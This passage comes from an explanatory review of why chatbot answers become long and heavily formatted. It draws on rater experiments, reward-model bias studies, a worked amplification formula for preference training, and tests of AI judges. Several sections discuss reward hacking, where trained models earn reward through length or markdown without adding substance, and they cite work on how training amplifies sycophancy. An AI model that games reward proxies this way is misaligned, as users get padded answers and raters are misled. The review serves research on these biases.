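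The crowdworkers' result is hard to explain by usefulness, since extra sentences of bad advice make an answer worse. Many crowdworkers may have been paying little attention, even though they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Their ratings were bunched around 1,000, and they agreed with the experts only slightly more than chance. But careless clicking alone would make all the answers look equally good rather than favour the longer ones, so some crowdworkers must have been responding to length or to something that came with it.

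Experts also preferred longer answers. Among correct answers, they rated the long version 133 points above the short one, compared with 121 for the crowdworkers. When Wu and Aji asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, experts rated the long correct answers 229 points above the short ones for helpfulness, while crowdworkers rated them 62 points higher. A correct answer of 100 words normally contains more information than one of 50, so people who read carefully have good reason to prefer it.

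In the separate accuracy ratings, both groups scored the short correct version lower than the long one, even though neither contained a factual error. The gap was 93 points among crowdworkers and 140 among experts, who were the more careful judges. Raters may have taken length as a sign of accuracy or counted missing detail as inaccuracy. A good overall impression could also have raised every separate score.

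Each expert compared only ten pairs of answers, and the 200 comparisons were spread over 12 versions, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But crowdworkers and experts differ so widely on the long answers with major errors that sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Experts, non-experts and AI judges

*Feedback Forensics* reports less dramatic results from a much larger dataset, MultiPref, in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo each judged about 10,000 pairs of answers. A separate AI model decided which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as verbosity. The analysis then measured how often the judges' choices matched the trait, on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of zero means the trait was unrelated to the choices or seldom differed between answers. If the two answers always differed in verbosity, a score of 0.30 would mean that judges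 picked the wordier one 65% of the time.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26 and −0.27 | −0.31 and −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts favoured wordy answers less than non-experts did, but they still showed most of the preference. If the preference came entirely from people who could not judge the content, we would expect a larger gap between the two groups. There was hardly any gap for bold and italic text.

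The gap that does exist between experts and non-experts has more than one possible cause. *Feedback Forensics* suggests that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. Another possibility is that experts need less explanation, and so value a detailed answer less than beginners do. In that case both groups would be judging the content, but they would disagree because their needs differ.

In the same analysis of about 10,000 Arena conversations from 2024, voters favoured structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) somewhat more than factual correctness (0.11). These scores don't show that voters care more about formatting than correctness, because both answers to a question are often correct and the AI model that labelled them may have missed errors. Hedging is the only part of the chatbot style that seems to lose votes. Answers that admitted more uncertainty or limitations scored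 −0.05, and those with a more evasive tone scored −0.07. Both effects are small, but they suggest that chatbots hedge for some reason other than people liking caution.

### How much of an answer raters read

Raters can only value what they read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 crowdworkers read pairs of answers while comparing them. The screen blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed roughly what each person read and for how long.

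The crowdworkers rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on. They skipped more of the answers they rejected than of those they chose, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that people often decide before they have finished reading. The answers averaged only about 135 words. If people skip the ends of answers that short, they may well skip more of longer ones.

This skipping weakens the idea that people prefer long answers purely for their content, since people can't benefit from a paragraph they haven't read. But readers can have good reasons to skip. A reader who sees an obvious mistake in the second sentence has little reason to continue, and one who finds the needed fact near the top may stop there and still be glad of the detail below. Pairs of raters who disagreed had read about the same share of the text as pairs who agreed, so there is no sign that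 skipping made the judgments less consistent. The blurred screen also slowed people down, which may have led them to skip more than usual.

### The same words delivered in two ways

A recent study of Compar:IA, the French voting site, shows that votes can change even when the text stays the same. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to request a new answer or replay a stored one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, typically over 4.3 seconds. Stored answers were supposed to appear at a similar pace, but a software fault shortened the pauses, so a stored answer typically appeared in full on its side of the screen within 0.3 seconds.

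In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), who also reanalysed PRISM, found 265 texts that had received clear votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared all at once. The texts won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors saw each text at different times and against different opponents, so this was not a perfect experiment. But a second comparison, using the random draw between fresh and stored answers to the same prompt, showed a similar drop of 25.8 percentage points.

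Visitors could attach labels to their votes, and they used them to rate the replayed text as worse in substance. Voters were 23 points less likely to call the same words complete when they appeared at once, 12 points more likely to call them superficial and 7 points more likely to call them incorrect. So something other than the content can lead a voter to complain about the content. This supports the reading of PRISM in which people sincerely report an impression without knowing what produced it.

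The study does not show why people preferred text that appeared gradually. They may have taken it as a sign that the model was working on their question. Chen and colleagues point to research from before chatbots in which people valued work more when they saw signs of effort. Kruger and colleagues reported in 2004 that people rated poems and paintings more highly if they believed the works had taken longer to make. In experiments published in 2011, Buell and Norton found that users of a mock travel site valued the service more when they could watch it searching, even though the results were identical.

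But text that appears gradually may also be easier to follow than a block that arrives all at once. If so, the replayed answers lost because they were harder to read, not because of a false sign of quality. The votes are consistent with both explanations.

Answers that appeared gradually did not win noticeably more often when slow servers delayed them. The best estimate is that doubling the wait slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points. This counts against the suggestion, made about Scale AI's voting site, that people read a delay as careful thought. It also makes it unlikely that long answers win simply because they take longer to arrive. By contrast, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its opponent, and otherwise similar, had a 13.9-point higher chance of winning.

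Replayed answers received fewer thumbs-up, but the size of this effect may differ in other settings. Ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers that the site could have replayed, and many were short questions such as "What is the capital of France?" A stored answer also usually appeared next to one that was still being written, which made the contrast obvious. When both answers were replays, the drop in thumbs-up was about half as large.

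Neither this study nor Wu and Aji's varied the layout while keeping the words the same. The evidence for readability therefore comes mostly from associations like those in PRISM, which cannot show whether a list helped the reader or merely looked organised.

### Many people ask for more detail

Many people ask for longer answers, so they are not simply fooled by length. In PRISM's open comments, Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for a longer or more detailed answer from 24% of participants, and at least one for a shorter answer from 7%. They found praise for detail from 32% and for brevity from 12%. Their word-matching rules caught only about a fifth of such requests and included some false matches, so the true shares could be considerably higher.

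Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. When people ask for detail and then rate it highly, that is good evidence that they care about content.

However, the typical answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, because the study capped response length and used models from 2023. People understandably wanted more, and they might ask a model that writes 400 words for less. The figures show that many people found short answers too thin, but we can't conclude from them that today's longer answers are the right length.

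### How far people differ

People favour longer answers on average, but they differ widely in how much. Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each PRISM participant rewarded length, after adjusting for how widely that person spread their ratings. The average weight was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would tend to rate a longer answer lower than an otherwise similar short one, and roughly one in six would reward length at least 1.7 times as strongly as the average person. Participants differed about half as much in how strongly they rewarded lists and headings.

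After the team accounted for prompt length and conversation type, people still differed almost as much in how heavily they weighted length. The differences therefore did not arise only because some people habitually ask questions that need long answers.

Rankings of models also vary from person to person, although it is unclear how much of the variation is real. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. The average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with one method and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model. Gârbacea and colleagues take this as evidence that overall rankings fail most users. But some users had cast as few as 25 votes on about 20 models, so chance would have distorted many of the individual rankings. The two methods should also have agreed better if the votes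 contained enough information. The study did not examine whether users disagreed about length or layout.

Even in PRISM, where stable differences between people seem to exist, it was hard to identify each person's preferences. Participants held a median of six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weight on length from two random halves of those conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. The best personal information they tried improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant improved them by 1.11. PRISM-X, a later study that brought back 530 of the participants, also found only marginal gains from training on an individual's own ratings.

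A developer with only a few ratings from each user will therefore do better by predicting the average preference, even though a noticeable minority prefers shorter answers. Asking people directly may work better. Of the 12 kinds of personal information the team tested, only comments from a person's other conversations, including requests for longer or shorter answers, clearly improved the predictions.

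## How preference training amplifies a mild preference

If raters choose the formatted answer 56% of the time, standard preference training can produce a model that formats far more than 56% of its answers, because it reinforces whatever scores better instead of matching the proportions in the votes. The reward model may add to the excess by giving more weight to length or layout than raters do, but training can exaggerate the preference even when the reward is accurate.

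### How reward models learn to favour length

Predicting the preferred answer from accuracy requires knowledge of the subject, but a reward model can use length as a clue on any topic. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public datasets and compared them with a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Accuracy of "pick the longer" | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of reward with length |
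|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | A model told to write helpful and unhelpful answers | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The last column compares eight answers to the same prompt. WebGPT's raters picked the longer answer only slightly more often, but the reward followed length closely, and the reward model had apparently learned little else. When the team balanced the WebGPT data to remove the advantage of longer answers, the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing.

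Singhal and colleagues also recorded how confidently each reward model ranked its own training pairs. For most pairs, confidence stayed close to zero, meaning the model scored the two answers about the same. The pairs it ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred. Its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. A fairly small set of easy examples, in which picking the longer answer was correct, seems to have strongly influenced the whole model.

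Rater mistakes can add to the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues from theory, without experimental evidence, that random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, while errors that lean in one direction survive into the reward model. The crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's experiment leaned toward length, rating long answers with major errors above short correct ones. When raters can't check an answer, their ratings reflect accuracy less, but they can still see which answer is longer.

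Even when raters vote carefully, many different reward functions can fit their comparisons, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*. If complete answers are usually long, a reward for length and a reward for completeness will predict the votes about equally well. The difference matters during preference training, when a model can earn the reward for length by writing more without covering more.

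### The amplification formula

If training only maximised the average reward, the model would learn to give its highest-scoring answer every time, however small the lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that maximised the reward would always give the first answer.

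Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximises:

average reward − beta × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old probability, and averages this over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. Beta sets the strength of the penalty, so a small beta lets the model move further. The best possible result has a simple form:

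new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / beta)

DPO starts from the same formula.

Now suppose that formatted and plain answers start out equally common, and that the reward model scores formatted answers 0.25 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap matches raters who choose the formatted answer 56% of the time, since sigmoid(0.25) is 0.56. Dividing the formula for formatted answers by the one for plain answers gives:

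new odds of formatting = old odds × exp(0.25 / beta)

Before training, the odds that the model formats an answer are 1 to 1. Training at beta = 1 changes them to exp(0.25), or 1.28 to 1, so the model formats 56% of its answers. With the same rater preference but beta = 0.1, the odds become exp(2.5), or about 12.2 to 1, and the model formats 92% of its answers.

If the model formatted every answer, its average reward would rise by 0.125, and its distance from the starting model would be 0.69. The penalty is beta times that distance. At beta = 1, the penalty is 0.69, much larger than the gain. At beta = 0.1, it is only 0.069, so the model scores higher overall by moving most of the way toward formatting everything.

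The result also depends on how common formatting was before training. This table keeps the reward gap at 0.25.

| Share formatted before training | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.1 | Beta = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 58% | 98% |
| 50% | 56% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The trained model matches the raters' 56% only when it starts from an even split and beta is 1. A model that already formats 90% of its answers will format slightly more, even if the penalty is strong and the raters are nearly indifferent. Xiao and colleagues make the general point that the penalty passes on the starting model's habits, even if the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly. A habit learned from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning can therefore grow during preference training.

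### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that training reaches the best possible result. Real training runs usually stop earlier, which would leave the share of formatted answers closer to its starting value.

It also assumes that the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a gap of 0.25 corresponds to a 56% preference. Only the ratio of reward to beta matters, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by ten. Published values of beta are therefore hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO and started at 0.01 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04, and one run by Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02. If the scores were on the Bradley-Terry scale, the three smaller values would turn the 56% preference into formatting on nearly every answer,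 but the effect would be weaker if the reward model's scores were closer together.

Singhal and colleagues found some direct evidence that beta matters. When they raised it from 0.04 to 0.12, the average answer from the model trained on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120, close to the starting average of 100. The change made little difference to length on the other two datasets.

A third assumption is that formatted and plain answers have the same spread of scores apart from the gap of 0.25. If a few plain answers score extremely well, they can dominate the result when beta is small. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that such outliers can reverse the direction of the change. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its mathematics applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks.

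The example also keeps the starting model fixed. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained in rounds and measured each round's distance from the model the previous round produced. Under the formula, each round would multiply the odds again, so two rounds at beta = 0.1 would take formatting from 50% to over 99%.

Finally, the gap of 0.25 is borrowed from Arena's 2024 coefficient for length. The coefficients for formatting were much smaller.

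### When amplification goes against what people want

If the 56% held for every question, a model that formatted 92% of its answers would be doing what most raters want. But suppose the 56% is an average over two kinds of question, and 80% of raters want formatting for the first kind but only 32% for the second. With an ideal reward model, which would learn the difference, training would increase formatting on the first kind and reduce it on the second. With a reward model that learned only the average, training would increase formatting on both, against the wishes of most raters on the second kind. The French votes suggest that this is a realistic worry, since bold text was associated with winning far more often in requests for advice than in translation.

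### Why formatting grows faster than accuracy

Preference training changes how often a model gives the answers it is already capable of giving. If its answers never have a certain trait, there is nothing for training to increase. When training pressure is light, the result that Shapira and colleagues prove comes to roughly this (they define beta the other way up, as the strength of the reward):

change in share ≈ share × (1 − share) × reward gap / beta

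A model might put lists in half of its answers but solve one kind of hard problem only once in twenty attempts. For lists, share × (1 − share) is 0.25, and for correct solutions it is 0.0475. If the reward gap were the same for both, the share of answers with lists would at first grow about five times as fast as the share of correct solutions.

In practice the difference may well be larger, because a model can earn rewards for using lists on thousands of unrelated questions, while getting more answers right takes different knowledge for each subject. A reward model can also detect a list without error, but it may not recognise the correct solution.

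Formatting can spread even when the reward model gives no reward for it. According to the proof, a trait becomes more common if the starting model's answers with that trait tend to get higher rewards, whatever the reason for those rewards. Suppose a reward model gives detailed answers an extra 0.25 and gives lists nothing. Half the answers are detailed, and lists appear in 80% of the detailed answers and 20% of the others. At beta = 0.1, the share of detailed answers rises from 50% to 92%. The share of answers with lists rises from 50% to 75%, because detailed answers tend to have them.

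So a model that formats more after training may not have been rewarded for formatting. Raters could prefer only detail and still get more lists, because the lists come with the detail. This matters for both the taste explanation and the training explanation.

### Training for length alone

The best-known demonstration that length can drive preference training is from 2023, when Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, with PPO and the three reward models described above. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

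The team then asked how much of the increase in reward came from length. They grouped answers by length in bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In the run with the stronger penalty, which produced more overlap, improvement within bands made up 15% of the gain.

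The next experiment replaced the learned reward with one based on length alone. An answer got the highest score if it hit a target length (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD), and a lower score the further it fell from the target. The table shows how often each method beat the starting model, with the average length in brackets. In the last column, the team did no further training and picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model.

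| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Stack | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| RLCD | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

The length-only reward produced nearly all of the improvement that the learned reward models did, even though those models were trained on tens of thousands of preferences.

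Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer answers than length-only training did, but they won less often. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model also made the length-only answers longer and less successful on those two datasets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to be more descriptive to reach the target length. A reward for length may therefore have produced some useful detail.

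The judges were also AI models that simulate human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may have a length bias of their own. The experiment shows that a crude reward was enough to score well with those judges. It is an inference that the trained models wrote more than people wanted. The WebGPT data come closest to a human benchmark. Raters picked the longer answer 55.7% of the time, and training more than doubled the length of the model's answers. This resembles the worked example, but nobody asked people whether 230 tokens was too many.

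### Reward models and formatting

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues extended this work from length to formatting. In the Arena votes they counted, winning answers were only modestly longer than losing ones. To test how reward models respond to formatting, they took answers that contained bold text or lists and removed only that feature, leaving the words unchanged. This gave 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often six models preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half.

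| Model | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50% |

The first four almost always favoured bold text, but their preference for lists ranged from none to very strong. Two developers who collected similar votes could still end up with models that format differently if they used different reward models.

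These percentages are not evidence of exaggeration on their own, although they look far higher than any preference that voters have shown. No people judged these pairs, and the test measures how consistently a reward model favours bold text, not how strongly. A reward model always gives a particular answer the same score, so one that adds 0.25 to every bold answer will score the bold version higher in 100% of pairs, even though that gap correctly predicts that only 56% of raters would choose it.

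Zhang and colleagues next examined how much data it takes to create such a preference. They began with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the answers, and removed every example containing bold text or lists. A reward model trained on the remaining data chose the version with a list 51% of the time, close to chance. They then added a few pairs in which the answer with a list ranked above the same answer without one.

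| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers lists | Prefers bold (after adding bold pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

Seven pairs in every thousand were enough to raise the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. These pairs gave an unusually clear signal because the two answers differed only in the list, and the list always won. The rest of the data contained no lists, so nothing in it offset the added pairs. In real preference data, formatted answers sometimes lose, and they differ in many ways from the answers they are compared with. The experiment shows how sensitive a reward model can be, but not how commercial reward models acquired their preferences.

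### Formatting under DPO and PPO

The team then used these reward models in preference training. Llama-3-8B-it, Meta's finished assistant, wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts. The reward model picked the best and the worst of the five, and the team trained the assistant on those pairs with DPO.

The assistant already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training with any of the four reward models increased its use of both, even with the baseline model, whose training data contained neither feature. The reward models trained with added bold or list pairs generally caused larger increases in the features they favoured.

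The baseline result is puzzling at first, because that reward model was almost indifferent to lists. Lists may have spread because the answers containing them were also longer or more thorough, and the reward model favoured those traits. The way the team built the pairs may also have contributed. Pairing the best answer with the worst discards the size of the difference between them, so a tiny advantage in score counts as a full win. If half of the answers had lists and nothing else affected the score, about 94% of the sets of five would contain both kinds, and an answer with a list would win in each of those sets. DPO would then train on a unanimous preference for lists, even if the original gap in score was slight. In practice, other differences between answers weaken this effect but don't remove it.

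Methods that keep collecting new answers during training increased formatting more than ordinary DPO did. For this comparison, the team started from an earlier version of Llama 3 that used less formatting. Ordinary DPO used 60,000 prompts at once, while the repeated version used 20,000 in each of three rounds, with new answers generated each time. After one round, the repeated version produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with three times as many prompts, and the amount kept rising in later rounds. PPO, which also generates answers as it trains, ended above ordinary DPO too.

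In these experiments, training made the models format more heavily than the starting model did. The experiments don't establish whether that was more formatting than people want, because no human readers compared the heavily formatted answers with lighter ones.

### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured the excess directly at one point in the process by having reward models and human raters judge the same pairs of answers. They took 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer to each. One version was longer or more structured, and they told GPT-4o to change nothing else. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, scored the same answers.

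The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The human figure appears to be 30 of the 89 pairs on which a majority agreed, so it has a margin of error of about ten points in either direction, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The fixed scores of a reward model can't fully explain the gap, because the reward models leaned towards the longer answer and people leaned against it.

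People disliked the longer version here, even though longer answers usually won the votes described earlier. Those longer answers often contained more information, whereas GPT-4o had been told only to add length, so Bharadwaj and colleagues seem to have measured how people respond to padding. The result fits the idea that raters value longer answers for the information they usually add, while reward models partly reward length itself.

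For structure, Bharadwaj and colleagues report no such gap between reward models and people. Models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, which suggests that people also chose it in the great majority of pairs. This is the closest study so far to the experiment that Zilinskas and colleagues called for, in which people judge the same answer with and without formatting, and it favours the taste explanation. However, the crowdworkers had passed a screening test for AI-related tasks, so most had probably read plenty of chatbot answers, and their preference could have come from that experience.

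The paper also leaves some doubt about how the team made the plain versions. For this step, it prints the instruction for removing flattery, probably because of a copying error. If the team did use that instruction, the two versions may have differed in more than structure.

The preference for lists is milder in the Skywork training data. When only one answer had a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two answers. They also found that length was linked to people's choices about as strongly in the training data as in their own test. If so, the reward models' preference for longer answers must have arisen during training in some way other than simply copying the data.

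### Newer reward models

More recent reward models don't all favour length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a much longer correct answer (477 words on average). A reward model that scored only correctness would rank each correct answer above the wrong one equally often.

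The oldest of the five models, released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023, was evidently responding to length. It often chose correctly when the right answer was the long one, but did no better than chance when the right and wrong answers were of similar length. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

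The link between reward and length also seems weaker than it was in 2023. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same general-purpose prompt, the correlation averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, against 0.55 to 0.72 in the earlier study. The two studies used different prompts and answers, so the comparison is rough. The amplification formula applies equally to a preference for short answers, so a reward model that penalises length would make answers shorter during training. Some recent ChatGPT models are terser, which is consistent with this, although OpenAI could have achieved it in other ways.

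All five reward models penalised hedging. They chose the correct answer less often, by an average of 22.6%, when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Training on such scores should make this kind of hedging rarer, so the cautious summaries at the end of chatbot answers probably come from something else.

This study measured reward models against correct answers and did not ask people to judge the same pairs. It therefore doesn't repeat the comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, and can't show whether newer reward models give length more or less weight than people do.

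Two tests set style against quality more systematically. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which has three versions of each right and wrong answer: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown. In its hardest part, the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from real Arena votes. It keeps only pairs in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown. The test therefore includes human judgment, but only from votes that went against length, so a reward model that valued length exactly as much as the average voter could still do badly.

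Both tests also measure only which answer scores higher, but the effect of training depends on how much higher. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different assistants. With the same beta, a reward model that scores formatted answers 0.025 higher would raise the share of formatted answers from 50% to 56%, and one that scores them 0.25 higher would raise it to 92%.

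## Style from guidelines, model-written data and AI judges, and where hedging comes from

A model can pick up the chatbot style even if no rater prefers it. The people who write its example answers may be following a developer's instructions, or the examples may come from an older chatbot that already had the style. A developer can also replace raters with an AI judge, a language model that compares answers. Hedging helps test these possibilities because, unlike length and lists, it does not seem to win votes.

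### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes part of the guidance OpenAI gave the contractors who helped train InstructGPT, the models that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that the models reflect their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

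The published excerpt lists clear language and "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. This advice on length goes against the chatbot style, and the excerpt does not mention headings, lists or bold text. In borderline cases, contractors were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which might favour polite, thorough answers.

The excerpt comes from the final evaluation of the models, and OpenAI changed its instructions during the project. Contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The excerpt is therefore only a rough guide to the instructions for labelling the training data.

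The example answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts the contractors made up and 39 for prompts from OpenAI's customers. Many tasks needed only a label or a phrase, such as the sentiment of a tweet, so the short answers may reflect the tasks rather than the contractors' preferences. But a model that learned only from these examples would write briefly, so they are unlikely to explain why later chatbot answers were long. Other companies, or OpenAI in later years, may have asked their writers for more structure.

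### Copying the answers of earlier assistants

Paying people to write thousands of example answers is expensive, and an existing assistant can produce them cheaply. A model trained on those answers will also learn their layout. Supervised fine-tuning penalizes the model for each token of an example, including Markdown's number signs and asterisks. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so if 92% of the examples contain lists, a well-trained model will use lists in about 92% of its answers to similar questions.

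Copying therefore preserves a habit, while preference training can exaggerate it, and the two can combine. Suppose one developer's raters choose formatted answers 56% of the time, and preference training at beta = 0.1 raises the model's use of formatting from 50% to 92%, as in the earlier example. A second developer trains a new model on the first model's answers, and the new model also formats about 92% of the time, even though the second developer has collected no votes. If the second developer then runs preference training with the same mild preference and the same beta, the share rises to over 99%.

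A direct test would train one copy of a base model on human answers and another on an assistant's answers to the same questions, and count the formatting before and after training. Qiu and colleagues' stage-by-stage comparison of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 is only indirect evidence, because it does not show how much of either model family's formatting came from earlier assistants. Models very probably copy the style of model-written answers whenever developers train on them, but how much this copying contributes to today's style is unknown.

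### AI judges and the weight of style

Developers use AI judges to label preference data, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, and to score finished models on benchmarks. A judge's preferences can influence a model directly through the labels, or indirectly when developers keep the training methods that score well.

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark with 500 questions. Its judge, a version of GPT-4, writes its own answer to each question, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. It compares each pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model.

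Judges on the benchmark normally give only an overall verdict. The team also asked for separate verdicts on five criteria and let each judge decide how much each criterion should count. They then measured how closely the models' scores on each criterion correlated with their overall scores. The table shows the average correlation for four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
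|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The near-perfect correlation for style is weaker evidence than it looks. The same judge gave all the scores, so it may have rated an answer's style highly because it already favoured the answer. "Style" could also mean tone or clarity, and the correlations compare averages for whole models, when a model may be good or bad at several things at once. The low correlation for conciseness is more informative, because a judge that favoured an answer overall should have rated its conciseness highly too.

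In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues took their top-scoring model's answers, altered one quality at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. GPT-4o-mini also wrote most of the altered versions, with instructions to keep the factual claims. For the incorrect version, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
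| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A model that had been winning half its comparisons would win 43.5% of them if every answer contained a wrong fact, but only 18.5% if its answers were compressed. Part of this gap may arise because the judge can easily miss a single wrong fact in a long answer, while extreme compression is obvious and may remove useful explanation. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers made similar choices.

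The top-scoring model was built on the small Llama 3 8B and ranked above a version of GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues describe its answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. Its developers trained it on Magpie, a dataset of questions and answers generated by Llama 3 assistants, and then with DPO, a form of preference training. Copying the Magpie answers and preference training may both have contributed to this style, which the judge rewarded.

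The judge's preferences overlap a good deal with those of human voters. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto scores had a correlation of 0.81 with votes on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. The Chatbot Arena votes correlated somewhat better with those tests, at 0.68 for HELM and 0.65 for LiveBench, though eight models are too few to conclude much from the difference.

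### The same content with and without markdown

More recently, Soumik (2026) tested layout directly in *Judging the Judges* by giving five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. He presented each pair in both orders so that a preference for whichever answer came first would not be mistaken for a preference for markdown. In other pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other, and the extra text was mostly filler.

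The judges could also call a tie. Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one. A score of 1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer answer, and 0 means it chose the two equally often.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
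| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

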